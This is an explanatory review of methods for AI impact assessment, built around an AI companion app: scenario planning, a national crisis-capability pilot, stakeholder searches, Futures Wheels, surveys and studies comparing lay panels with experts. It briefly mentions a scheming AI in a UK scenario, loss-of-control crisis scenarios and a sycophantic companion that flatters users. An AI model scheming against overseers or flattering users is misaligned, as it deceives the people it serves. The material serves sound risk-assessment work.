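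Of these methods, assumption-based planning looks like the best starting point for a small company, because it needs only a plan and some candid people. Adaptive pathways would suit the safeguards most likely to become less effective over time. A full computer search makes sense where a credible model already exists, which may be true for floods but not yet for friendships between people and AI.

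### A pilot for national AI crises

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to governments. In this paper, a capability is something a government can do in an emergency, not something an AI can do. Defence and disaster planners like to list capabilities because a single capability may be useful in many crises, while a plan for one crisis may not suit the next. For example, influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for the symptomless spread of Covid-19.

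The pilot's library has 28 scenarios (29 by another count in the same paper) in four classes, which are loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class, the team chose three features with two values each. For cyberattacks, the features are whether someone intends the outcome, whether few or many actors have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The team looked for scenarios across all eight combinations in each class and preferred the more severe ones when several fitted. They wanted variety because 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a US national list of emergency capabilities had concerned terrorism.

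The team derived 65 response capabilities by pairing functions with targets. Pairing "contain" with "deployment", for example, gives the ability to cut off an AI system that is already in use. The functions came from the stages of incident response and from published plans for AI emergencies, and the targets include models, computing power and infrastructure. For each scenario, raters judged whether a capability would meet a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

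The team then ranked the capabilities under different decision rules. One rule counted the scenarios in which a capability would help without severe side effects, and another counted only those in which it would change the course of the crisis. A rule they label "minimax" favours capabilities that have no substitute and does not involve regret. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under every rule except the one that counted only decisive effects. There, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off deployed systems came top with 32%. If the general pattern holds, a government could start on coordination before its ministers agree about how much risk to accept.

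Needs varied about as much within a class of threat as between classes, which is the most interesting finding for other assessors. Some loss-of-control scenarios made as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities indispensable, while one scenario about concentration of power made none indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues infer that planners learn more from a scenario's features than from the name of its class. An entry in the companion's register that just reads "emotional dependence" might have the same problem, because dependence that a company designs for to sell subscriptions needs a different remedy from dependence that develops by accident.

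This evidence is thin because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and the people who built the library also did the rating. They say they consider the results tentative. The classes also differed in the gap between what scenarios called for and what a government could improvise. This gap was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks, so knowing the class may still help in deciding how much to prepare in advance.

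The team gave every scenario equal weight to avoid having to predict which would happen. They acknowledge that this isn't neutral, because the most common kind of scenario in the library then counts the most. Their library leans towards rapid progress. Each scenario fits at least two of the five worlds in AI Scenarios 2030, but that is an easy test to pass, and by the team's own rough coding the library's fit with Slow Burn is only 14%. Sarma and colleagues lean the same way, since they assume that current trends in investment and progress will broadly continue and don't examine a long stagnation in detail.

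The Government Office for Science covers slow progress much better, but leaves readers to work out what to do in each scenario. An assessor could combine the two approaches by taking a varied set of scenarios from the office and asking, as Mengesha and colleagues do, what someone would need to be able to do in each. In the companion's slow-progress scenario, for example, someone would need to be able to close the service gradually and delete users' data before a buyer could get it.

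### Vivid scenarios and missing ones

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true as told. If a scenario has five independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all of them occur is about 33%. The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its five scenarios, so readers may treat them as equally likely. They may also remember the scheming AI in the Take-Off scenario better than the market slump in the Slow Burn scenario.

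Scenario writers also choose what to make vivid, so a company that writes its own scenarios can easily make the inconvenient ones hard to take seriously. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 computing papers that use scenarios. They quote an earlier scholar's view that scenarios are "always selective and political", and note that scenarios can promote a business strategy or bring in people whom technologists usually ignore.

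An improbable scenario can help test a decision, as long as nobody treats it as a forecast. For each measure it suggests, the assessors can ask how likely the scenario would have to be for the measure to be worthwhile. Suppose a plan for closing the companion gradually loses 1 point whatever happens and saves 30 points if the company fails. The plan is worthwhile if failure is more than about 3% likely, and most start-ups should accept that. A measure that loses 10 points for the same saving would need a probability above a third, and a frightening story wouldn't be enough to justify it.

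Sarma and colleagues add that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The harms of too much caution are easier to overlook because they are delayed and spread over many people. If the company holds the companion back, a widower who would have enjoyed talking to it won't complain, because he won't know what he missed.

A future that nobody put in the set is harder to deal with. The UK's scenarios already provide an example. In both of the slow-progress worlds published in June 2026, AI in 2030 is still limited at producing novel insights, but by September 2026, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Progress in other areas could still slow down, and people could still be reluctant to use AI, but none of the five scenarios combines brilliant AI with low adoption. The office mentions that this combination is possible, but explains that its scenarios generally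 assume more capable AI will be more widely used.

Adding scenarios helps only up to a point, because people struggle to think carefully about 32 futures, and the missing one may depend on a factor nobody listed. Dewar admits that starting from a plan's assumptions doesn't guarantee a complete set either. The Government Office for Science suggests also testing plans against three kinds of shock: a policy expected to work fails, a trend expected to continue stops, or something unexpected happens. For the companion, the age check might fail, the supplier might stop improving its model, or a rival might close and send thousands of grieving users to the app in a week.

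The scenarios will still leave out some futures, so Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to undo applies too. If the company can switch off the memory feature for every user within a day, it can do so in response to dependence, blackmail or a problem it didn't foresee in any scenario.

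## Choosing participants and ways to draw out harms

The assessors' findings about the companion in each scenario depend partly on who takes part in the assessment. The daughter whose father has stopped calling her will never open the app, so she won't appear in the company's customer data or in any test of the app's design. The assessors have to think of people in her position, find some, and ask them questions they can answer.

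### Listing who is affected

An assessor can start by making separate lists of direct stakeholders, who build, run or use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without interacting with it. Indirect stakeholders are harder to think of, and a snowball search helps to find them. The assessor asks each person listed who else the system affects, adds any new roles, and then asks people in those roles the same question.

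*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes a version in enough detail to copy. The search starts with developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. Each names other roles, not individuals, that the system significantly affects or that have influence over it. The searcher merges near-duplicates and repeats the question until a round adds no new role or the search reaches a preset number of rounds. Zhou and colleagues had language models play the roles, but an assessor can ask real people by phone.

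For the companion, a user might name her husband and her mother, and a regulator might name a suicide helpline. The mother might then name her daughter's school, and the helpline's manager might name the volunteers who answer calls on nights when the app is down. If the school counsellor names only parents and helplines, and nobody else names anyone new, the search ends.

This stopping rule shows only that the people asked can't think of anyone else. If they all know each other, they may all miss the same group, so it is better to start with several people who have no connection to each other. Merging roles also needs care. The mothers of a 13-year-old user and a 35-year-old user are both parents, but the product could harm them in different ways.

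The list will usually be too long to recruit someone for every role. The assessor should prioritise roles that could suffer severe or lasting harm, then look for a spread of age, sex, income and background within them. Twelve contented users of different ages and ethnicities could all fail to mention what it is like to depend on the app. The companion's panel needs someone who has tried to give it up, someone whose partner uses it every night, and someone who lost a companion when another service closed. It may be unsafe to recruit some people, such as children or users in crisis, for a group discussion. A parent, a former user or a counsellor can describe part of their experience instead.

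### Two kinds of expertise

*Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (Kahn and Kohli, 2024) distinguishes domain experts, who have professional training in a field such as law or data science, from experiential experts, who know an issue from living with it or being close to someone who does. In its analogy of designing an aeroplane, engineers should decide how strong the wings need to be, and passengers should judge whether the seats are comfortable.

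Kahn found in rural Togo that what people said about privacy depended heavily on how she asked. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had used machine learning on mobile phone metadata (records about people's phone use) to decide who would receive cash. Kahn first asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of such data, and often got blank stares. She and her colleagues then used pictures and stories to explain what the records contained, and asked villagers how they would feel if their spouse, their village or the government saw them. This time the villagers said a lot, much of it about relatives and neighbours, whom privacy specialists had largely overlooked.

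The people assessing the companion app could make the same mistake by asking a widower about the risks of persistent memory. He could more easily say how he would feel if his son read what he had told the app. They should ask an engineer whether deleted conversations remain in a backup.

### Representing people or finding rare harms

An assessor may want to know how common a problem is, or what problems exist at all. These aims need different samples.

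Suppose one user in 100 becomes so attached to the companion that they stop seeing friends. A random sample of 12 users has about an 11% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.99¹²), and a 95% chance would take about 300 users. By asking a support group for people who overuse the app, the assessor might find three in a week. But if three of the 12 panellists came from that group, the assessor couldn't conclude that a quarter of all users are dependent. To estimate that share, the assessor needs a random sample, or one that closely matches the population.

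Mixed recruitment can look more representative than it is. Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025), in *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, recruited 76 members of the public in Nigeria, Japan and Germany for workshops on generative AI. Community organisations passed on the invitation, and the researchers picked from the volunteers so that each group mixed sexes, ages and levels of knowledge about AI. They rightly don't claim that the participants represent their countries. People who volunteer to spend hours discussing AI tend to be interested in it, so those who want nothing to do with it were probably missing. At least 96% of participants in each country said afterwards that generative AI could be part of a desirable future.

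### Four procedures

Researchers call any procedure for drawing out people's judgments elicitation. These four suit different purposes, and the figures come from the studies described below.

| Procedure | People | Time | Output | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures Wheel | Groups of 3 to 7 | 1 hour 45 minutes | A map of consequences in three rings | Anchoring on early ideas or a starting list |
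| Scenario writing | About 100, each working alone | About 45 minutes | Short stories with reasons | A blank page; answers written by AI |
| Structured survey | Hundreds or thousands, each alone | 20 to 30 minutes | Percentages and ratings | Missing any harm that its writer didn't think of |
| Deliberative workshop | Several groups of 4 to 7 | 3.5 to 6 hours | Rated consequences and proposed measures | Dominant speakers |

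#### The Futures Wheel

A Futures Wheel begins with one change written in the middle of a large sheet of paper. Participants ask what would happen next and write the answers in a ring around it. They then ask the same question about each answer, and continue until there are three rings.

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, used this method on a chatbot companion with groups of four to seven, paying each person £20. They avoided smaller groups because these can produce too narrow a range of ideas, and larger ones because people wait too long to speak and dominant speakers take over. The workshops in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) used groups of seven to nine, so the upper limit isn't a firm rule.

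To run one for the companion:

1. Write "AI companions have become common" in the middle, and choose someone to take notes.
2. Give everyone five minutes to write down direct consequences in silence, then put these in the first ring.
3. For each one, ask "If this happens, what happens next?" and fill the second ring. Repeat for the third.
4. Mark each consequence as good, bad or neutral, group similar ones, and suggest a measure for each bad one.

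Part of the result might look like this (the entries are invented):

| First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Users talk to the companion most evenings | They turn down invitations | Clubs and choirs lose members and close, including for people who never used the app |
| Users tell it about their relatives' illnesses | A sister finds out that the app has stored her diagnosis | Families stop confiding in anyone who has a companion |
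| Users ask it about symptoms | Some see a doctor later than they would have | Clinics treat more advanced illness |
| A shy user rehearses a hard conversation | He rings his brother after ten years | The brother's children gain an uncle |

Several of the third-round entries are systemic risks, which spread beyond individual users to institutions or society. They are the most speculative entries because they depend on every earlier step happening. An assessor should treat them as possibilities to investigate.

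Entries should be specific enough for someone to act on. Govers and colleagues told participants that "mental health" was too vague, but that a sycophantic relationship with the companion, where it flatters the user, was specific enough for a developer to address.

Two of their rules could hide harms. As they describe the method, an impact enters the first ring only if everyone agrees that it is plausible. This keeps out silly ideas, but also any harm that only one participant has experienced, so the note-taker should keep disputed entries on a separate list. Participants also had to think as the company's developers and name risks that a developer team could realistically address. A participant who thought that nobody should sell the product to teenagers might have had nowhere to record that view.

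The wheel does seem to help people start listing harms. Govers and colleagues report that the two structured methods, the wheel and Empathy Mapping, clearly outperformed free-form brainstorming on the companion. In Empathy Mapping, a group picks a stakeholder and fills in what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. However, they ran each method only twice on this product, once with an AI assistant and once without, so a talkative group could explain much of the difference.

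Giving people a list of risks also helps them begin, but it can steer them. Zhou and colleagues gave lists to 11 teams of three or four young chatbot users before the teams drew their wheels. Five teams received risks from AI practitioners and averaged 5.2 new risks in each ring. The six teams that received risks from simulated stakeholders averaged 5.2, 8.7 and 7.2 across the three rings. The teams with the practitioners' list found slightly more risks to privacy and security, but fewer than half as many socioeconomic and environmental ones. With so few teams, chance may explain some of these differences. Every team had a list, so the experiment can't show whether a list is better than none. A cautious organiser would let the group complete the first ring before showing it any list.

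#### Scenario writing

In participatory scenario writing, each person writes a short story about life with the technology. Nobody can interrupt or dominate, and a story can show how a harm develops in an ordinary day.

For *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) recruited 135 people in the United States through an online panel and kept 106 of their stories. Participants read about what personal chatbots could and couldn't do, then wrote at least 1,000 characters of fiction with a setting, characters who want something, and events that lead to an impact. They then explained in at least 50 words why that impact mattered to them. The task took about 45 minutes on average and paid $9.75, with a $2 bonus for the best tenth.

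The researchers sorted the impacts by whether they were desirable and whether they fell on individuals or society. Desirable effects on individuals appeared in 47 stories and undesirable ones in 40. Desirable effects on society appeared in 5 and undesirable ones in 26. A few ideas, such as a fall in the birth rate as chatbot users become isolated, came from only one person. Someone searching for harms should keep these, because the number of people who mention a harm is a poor guide to how serious it would be.

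The instructions affect what people write. The background material had already mentioned inaccuracy, privacy and bias, so stories about those problems don't show that people would have thought of them unprompted. An earlier study of AI and the news, *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023), asked only for risks and negative impacts five years ahead. It also had each person write about a main character in their own role, whether news consumer, content creator or technology developer, after people in a trial run had struggled to imagine characters unlike themselves. For the companion, users and parents should likewise write about characters in their own role.

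AI-written stories are a serious problem for this method. The chatbot study banned AI help and blocked pasting, but a detection program still flagged 16 writers, and 14 of them withdrew when the researchers contacted them. The news study dropped 17 of its 156 stories for similar reasons and 20 more for being off topic. Today's models write better fiction, so detection is probably harder now. An assessor could instead ask people to tell their stories aloud in a short call. Calls would also suit people who dislike writing, who may be missing from these samples. In the news study, 84 of the 119 writers whose stories remained had a degree, and 106 were white.

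#### Structured surveys

In a structured survey, everyone answers the same questions, usually by choosing from fixed answers, so an assessor can count the results and repeat the survey later. Assessors mainly use it to measure how common a harm is after the other methods have suggested that it exists. For the companion, they might ask whether people have cancelled plans in the past month to keep talking to the app.

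One large example is the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which is separate from the Global AI Dialogues. It covers seven rounds of questions, held every other month, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The project aims for a globally representative sample and uses an AI-assisted interface to collect people's reasons as well as their answers. Repeating questions can show whether people's reliance on AI is growing, which a single workshop can't.

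With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, a percentage is usually accurate to within about three points. That is good enough for measuring a common experience, but if 1% of users have a serious problem, the sample will include only about ten of them. Respondents also can't report a harm that the fixed questions leave out. The assessor should therefore include an open question ("What, if anything, has got worse since you started using it?") and put it before the fixed ones, so that the listed harms don't influence the answer.

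#### Deliberative workshops

In a deliberative workshop, people learn about a subject, discuss it and try to reach conclusions together. The Global AI Dialogues are a good model because Hohendanner and colleagues describe every step. Participants sat in groups of four to seven, each with a facilitator who had two hours of training. Participants received €50 for a six-hour workshop in Germany, ₦37,500 for a six-hour workshop in Nigeria and ¥4,000 for a three-and-a-half-hour workshop in Japan.

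The day began with short talks and an exercise in which each group used AI to make a greeting card about its city. The groups then agreed on discussion rules, read summaries of local news stories, and chose a "what if" question, such as what would happen if every learner had a personal AI companion. They mapped the consequences in up to four rings, much like a Futures Wheel. When ideas began to run out, the facilitator handed out cards with questions about known kinds of risk. Handing the cards out late reduces anchoring, because people write down their own ideas first.

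Each participant then had three or four votes for the consequences most worth discussing. The groups rated how likely and serious the chosen consequences were and wrote down their reasons. Next, they agreed on an aim and mapped who would benefit, who was responsible, who might obstruct it, and who might gain nothing or be harmed. The researchers had added this last category to an existing method. One Nigerian group used it for retired people who didn't use AI to learn but could still suffer from other people's misunderstandings. Finally, the groups imagined they had achieved the aim and worked backwards to the measures needed, a method planners call backcasting.

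Confident speakers can dominate a discussion this long. The organisers asked everyone to give equal attention to all views, and facilitators watched how long each person spoke. Voting gives quiet people some influence, but any consequence that gets no votes is dropped from the later steps. An assessor looking for rare harms should keep the full map and have someone review the discarded entries.

### What companies do in practice

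Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the advice on involving stakeholders with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups. Twenty-six of the organisations presented involvement as a way to share decision-making power more widely, and 22 as a way to anticipate risks. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a specific system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

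The practitioners mostly involved people who mattered to sales. Typical end users took part in 58% of cases. Although 32% of practitioners said their system affected people who didn't use it, only 11% had involved any. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it, though with numbers this small the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

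Their reasons fit this pattern. The most common, given by 58%, was to understand stakeholders' needs, while only 11% wanted to give affected people a say. Outsiders mostly tested prototypes or ease of use, after the company had decided what the system was for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with the people it would affect, and nearly all said managers or client companies set those objectives.

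The sample doesn't represent the whole industry, because most respondents came from an online research panel and they were mainly men based in the UK. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who cared about it. If so, ordinary practice may be worse. The companion's maker could easily follow the same pattern by testing the app on subscribers, asking a lawyer to check it, and never speaking to the daughter.

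### Consultation for show

Critics say that some organisations consult people to look responsible, with no intention of changing anything. Interviews by Kallina and colleagues provide some evidence of this. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, and said that managers cared only about the bad press. Eight of the ten interviewees saw possible conflicts between their company's commercial interests and what stakeholders might say. These few accounts don't show how often companies consult in bad faith. A consultation can also be useless because it is badly timed, even if nobody intended that.

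To gauge a company's intentions, outsiders can ask what it had left undecided when it invited people to take part. If the companion app's memory feature is already built and advertised, participants may be able to improve the consent screen's wording but not question whether the app should remember their relatives' secrets. Late testing is fine for finding confusing buttons, as long as the company doesn't present it as public participation in the design. A company that means to listen would tell participants in advance which decisions they can affect, and include at least one that could cost it money, such as whether to sell to under-18s.

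Unpaid participation is another warning sign, especially when the consultants running the session are paid. It also excludes people who can't afford to give up an evening without pay, and they may be the most exposed to harm. Unpaid participation is not a warning sign in some cases, such as when a union official attends as part of a salaried job. Payment alone proves little, since a company can pay participants well and still ignore them.

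A record of what changed is the most useful thing to ask for. Nearly half of Kallina's interviewees said it was hard to get colleagues to act on what stakeholders had told them, so a summary of the discussion isn't enough. For each concern, the record should give the role of the person who raised it, the company's decision and the reason. Participants should be able to correct it. The companion app's record might show that users' relatives asked the company not to store medical details about them, and that the company agreed to delete those details after each conversation. It might also show that the relatives asked for a way to find out whether the app held information about them, and that the company refused because answering would reveal who its users were.

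## Whether diverse panels find harms that expert teams miss

Supporters of wide participation often say that outsiders notice harms that experts overlook. The relatives who asked whether the companion held information about them may be an example, but only if nobody in the company would have raised the point anyway. To learn whether diverse panels regularly find harms that experts miss, researchers have to compare them with expert teams working on the same product. Few have done so, and their results support a narrower claim than the one supporters often make.

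### What a fair test needs

Suppose the companion's maker wants to know whether a panel of users, relatives and helpline volunteers would find harms that its own developers and risk specialists miss. It could recruit six people for each group and give both groups the same product description, the same question and 45 minutes. If it gave the panel two hours, or told only the experts to think about society as a whole, any difference between the groups' lists of harms would partly reflect the extra time or the different instructions.

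Someone then has to go through the harms one by one and decide which entries describe the same harm. A developer might write "reduced offline socialising" where a user's sister writes "he stopped coming to Sunday lunch". Matching too loosely hides harms that only the panel found, because almost any complaint about the companion can go under "isolation", while matching too strictly exaggerates how many new harms the panel found. The matchers should therefore agree on a rule in advance, work separately, and not know which group wrote which entry.

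Raters next decide which harms are valid, meaning that the product could plausibly cause them and they would matter. The raters shouldn't know who suggested each harm either. An editor may first have to rewrite every entry in the same style, because the wording could reveal whether it came from a risk manager or a widower. Some raters should have lived with the product or something like it, since developers might dismiss as far-fetched the harms they hadn't thought of.

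The most useful result from comparing a diverse panel with an expert team is the number of valid harms that only one of them found. But a second group will probably find something new even if it is just like the first. If there are 40 valid harms and an expert team has a 50% chance of finding each one, it will find about 20. A second team of the same kind will also find about 20, of which about 10 will be new, or fewer if some harms are much easier to spot, because both teams will find those. In this example, a diverse panel that adds eight harms has added slightly fewer than a second expert team would. Testing whether the panel's diversity helps therefore requires a second expert team for comparison.

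An invented result might look like this:

| | Second expert team | Diverse panel |
|---|---|---|
| Harms listed | 22 | 26 |
| Valid harms, after merging repeats | 17 | 16 |
| Valid harms missing from the first expert team's list | 5 | 9 |

The panel listed more harms that the raters rejected, but it also added nine valid ones, compared with five from additional experts of the same kind. The company should still read all nine, because one of them may be a way for the companion to make a suicidal user worse, which would matter more than eight ways to annoy people. The company should also count the harms that the first expert team found and the panel missed, because that shows whether a panel could replace the experts.

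### Experts and laypeople on the same four products

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to this design. It examined four uses of AI, from mature to conceptual. The chatbot companion was already on sale. The AI toy, a soft toy that answers children's questions about science, was in a test release. The griefbot, which imitates a dead relative, had reached small trials. The "death app", which would match people who want to end their lives with providers, existed only as an idea.

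They recruited 42 experts and 42 laypeople in the United States. Each person worked alone on a screen through three rounds of a Futures Wheel. Six experts and six laypeople worked on each product without AI. Another six of each could ask an AI for suggestions, for every product except the companion.

The experts on the companion were software engineers, product developers and interface designers; those on the toy worked in education; those on the griefbot were psychologists; and those on the death app were doctors and nurses. Only the six companion experts resemble the team that would normally write an AI impact assessment. The laypeople were demographically mixed, though 16 of the 24 who worked without AI were 45 or older and none was under 25. Fröhling and colleagues did not choose them for their exposure to the products, so the griefbot group could have included a widow only by chance.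 The study therefore compares people with and without a relevant profession, and provides little evidence about what the people most affected would add.

On the companion, the experts produced 30 distinct risks and the laypeople 14. This is the comparison closest to the running example, and the experts' list was twice as long. For the other three products, the study also gives each group's number of systemic risks:

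| Product, without AI help | Experts' risks | Judged systemic | Laypeople's risks | Judged systemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI toy | 10 | 4 (40%) | 14 | 6 (43%) |
| Griefbot | 17 | 2 (12%) | 18 | 4 (22%) |
| Death app | 7 | 7 (100%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| All three | 34 | 13 (38%) | 52 | 20 (38%) |

The abstract describes laypeople's concerns as "generally less systemic" than the output of simulated participants, though a reader could easily think the comparison is with experts. Systemic risks made up the same overall share of the risks named by laypeople and by experts. Laypeople named a slightly higher number of systemic risks for each of the three products because they named more risks altogether.

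The results section also gives laypeople a share of 43% for the griefbot, which can't be right because the study counts 4 systemic risks out of 18, or 22%, and the appendix confirms the total. The 43% probably applies only to the toy. On the griefbot, laypeople were ahead of the psychologists by two risks, and with six people in each group, one thoughtful participant could account for that difference.

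Other counts in the study are also inconsistent. Fröhling and colleagues report that professionals rated 89 risks that people had thought of, but the appendix gives counts of 86 from the unaided groups on these three products and another 157 from the groups with AI help. Some of the shares may therefore have been calculated from only part of the lists.

The bigger limitation here is that a risk can be valid without being systemic. The raters used a definition adapted from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires a significant effect on international markets, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large. A risk that a child will lose her friends because she prefers the toy could fail this test and still be a good reason to change the toy. Companies often invite laypeople specifically to hear about harms of this size, so a low share of systemic risks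 doesn't make the laypeople's contributions less useful.

The raters were 120 decision-makers, designers, developers, lawyers and health professionals. None took part as a layperson. They also had to pass a check in which they saw a risk that the researchers considered systemic and agreed that it was. This probably made the ratings more consistent, but it removed people who understood the word differently. The raters didn't know where a risk came from, although the wording may have revealed it. For example, one entry for the griefbot was only "A lot of people could die".

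Fröhling and colleagues did not match the experts' risks with the laypeople's, so they can't say how many valid harms only one group found. The printed lists label each risk as a layperson's or an expert's, but the labels are probably wrong. For all four products, the total number of risks printed for both groups equals the number the appendix counts for laypeople alone. Another researcher would therefore struggle to match them from the lists, and readers can't safely use the labels to show what either group noticed.

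When participants could ask for AI suggestions, experts listed 23 risks instead of 10 for the toy, 33 instead of 17 for the griefbot and 32 instead of 7 for the death app. Laypeople listed 13 instead of 14, 33 instead of 18 and 23 instead of 20. Different people took part with and without AI, so these comparisons are only a rough guide. It is also unclear how much of the increase reflects participants' own thinking, because one button generated consequences for them. The results section says that 43% to 63% of the risks listed with AI help were systemic, but the introduction mentions a share as low as 24%.

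### Simulated agents and seven specialists

Fröhling and colleagues also gave the task to six simulated agents, all copies of the language model GPT-4.1 mini. They told each one to take one attitude to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. The agents worked through the same three rounds without seeing each other's answers. The model then sorted the consequences into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates. The researchers repeated the process 30 times for each product.

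On average, a run of six agents produced 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the product, and ended with 27 to 47 distinct risks. Six unaided people produced 7 to 30. The agents' figures are averages per run, so the 30 repetitions don't inflate them. The total number of distinct risks kept rising until about the twentieth run, so a single run misses some.

The agents had an advantage in the ratings. In the third round, they received instructions to identify "systemic consequences", along with essentially the same definition that the raters would later apply. The study describes the people as working through first-, second- and third-order consequences and doesn't mention giving them this definition. A separate panel of 170 professionals then judged 93% of the agents' risks systemic, but that figure mostly shows that the agents followed instructions. If the companion's maker wants its panel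 to identify more society-wide harms, it could start by asking for them.

The gap is also smaller in the individual ratings, which pool experts and laypeople. For the toy, raters called the agents' risks systemic 86% of the time and the unaided people's risks systemic 68% of the time. The figures were 78% and 52% for the griefbot, and 78% and 63% for the death app.

According to the results section, raters thought the risks people identified were more likely and more severe than those the agents identified. But in the appendix, the agents' risks had higher average severity for all three products. Their likelihood was about the same as that of people's risks for the toy and the death app, and higher for the griefbot. The appendix is the better source here because it gives the averages and the tests behind them.

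People did better on some qualities that help a company act. On a five-point scale, raters scored the unaided people's risks for the toy higher than the agents' on specificity to the product (3.54 against 3.02) and plausibility (4.06 against 3.81). People had a similar lead on the death app. But raters found the agents' risks for the griefbot much more useful for policy (4.03 against 3.16). The agents' weakness shows in their list for the companion, which includes "pervasive disruptions in international digital commerce", a risk that the companion's head of product would find hard to act on.

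The final part of the study is the most informative about missed harms. Seven specialists reviewed lists of risks for the toy, the griefbot and the death app. Fröhling and colleagues call them domain leaders, though four were doctoral students. They judged about 75% of the agents' risks systemic and found the lists broad, but together they added 19 risks that were missing.

Several of the additions are concrete. A child might tell only the toy that someone is hurting them, and a school or the police might never find out. Children might grieve when a company discontinues a toy they love. Blackmailers might use what a mourner told a griefbot. An assisted-dying app might steer women towards death in places where they have little access to healthcare. The first harm applies to the companion too, since its thirteen-year-old user may confide only in it.

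Only two or three specialists reviewed each product, yet they added six or seven risks to its list. Asking specialists what is missing from someone else's list therefore seems productive. But Fröhling and colleagues did not give laypeople the same task, so nobody knows whether laypeople would have added as many risks, or different ones.

The companion's maker could easily fill that gap. After finishing its own list, it could ask six users and relatives what is missing, and separately ask six outside developers the same question. Seeing a list can influence people's answers, but here it would influence both groups equally. The company would then only need to check which additions were valid and compare those from each group.

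### Surveys of the public and published lists

Two earlier studies included many more people but no parallel expert group. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited evenly across five ethnic categories and two age bands. The survey described an AI like those of the time and a much more capable one five to ten years ahead. Participants thought of tasks for both and picked the task they thought AI would change most. They then described the harm that would result if someone misused AI for that task, if AI did it badly, and if nobody ever developed AI for it.

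Mun and colleagues compared participants' answers with experts' published taxonomies of AI harm. Participants raised distrust of AI, distrust of institutions and stalled progress, which the researchers consider additions to the experts' lists or more detailed versions of harms already on them. Participants seldom mentioned the environmental harm AI causes or the treatment of the workers who label its training data, both of which experts had discussed.

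Few participants raised these additional concerns. Between 5% and 6% mentioned distrust of institutions, both for misuse and for poor performance. Reduced progress received the highest average harm score of any theme under misuse, 7.5 on an eight-point scale, but only about six people had raised it. Participants mentioned manipulation, false information and damage to mental health much more often, and experts had written about at least the first two.

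The comparison isn't a fair test, because the median participant spent 25 minutes on a task of their own choosing, while the experts had written long reviews of AI in general. One answer coded as distrust of institutions concerned "decreased trust in the medical professionals" when medical AI performs badly. A group of doctors assessing the same tool might well have named the same harm. It may be missing from a general taxonomy because the writers weren't thinking about hospitals.

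The coding adds some uncertainty. Three of the researchers coded about a quarter of the answers by hand, and GPT-4 coded the rest. When the researchers checked GPT-4 on hand-coded answers, agreement was moderate to substantial. Errors of that size hardly affect the count for a theme that a third of participants mention, but they could easily double or halve the count for one that six people mention.

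In *Particip-AI*, Mun and colleagues asked participants about the harm of not developing an AI use, a question that would improve an expert team's work as much as a panel's. One participant answered that not developing it would "deprive people of an opportunity to address their loneliness". Participants' ratings of such losses predicted their support for development better than their ratings of the harms of developing it did. The companion's risk specialists wouldn't list this lost opportunity if they were asked only for the product's risks, but the company can put the question to them as well as to a panel.

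*Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) used answers that online workers had given about 745 algorithms in US government documents. Up to five workers rated whether each algorithm could have negative effects on society and explained why. The researchers discarded poor explanations, which left 2,560. They grouped these with a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, and combined the results by hand into 21 topics. Some topics were areas of life, such as healthcare and education, and others were concerns, such as privacy, bias and financial cost.

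Each extra worker brought up new topics, but fewer as the number of workers approached five. This does not show that five people are enough for an impact assessment. Only 20% of the algorithms still had five usable explanations after filtering, and with just 21 broad topics, the count was bound to level off early. If one worker worries that a hacker will steal medical records and another that an employer will read them, both concerns count as privacy, although the remedies differ.

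The results show that people with no stake in a system can name serious harms quickly. One worker pointed out that a false alarm could lead officials to take a child away from a safe family. Fewer than 1% of the explanations mentioned children, but those that did were among the most negative. Barnett and Diakopoulos had no experts rate the same algorithms, so the results can't show that experts missed this harm, and a child-protection specialist would surely have named it.

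Together, the two studies give good reason to ask the public about possible harms when nobody else is going to look for them. They don't show whether a company that already has a competent team would find more harms by asking 300 members of the public than by adding six specialists.

### People who know an insult when they see one

Stereotyping is a harm that members of the stereotyped group should be better at noticing. A chatbot can be polite and helpful while assuming that a user is less able because of where she studied. Someone who has heard that assumption all her life may notice it at once, even if others see only a friendly answer.

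Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with a comparison group, which most studies lack. People targeted by a stereotype and people outside the targeted group judged the same conversations, and those in the group rated them as more harmful.

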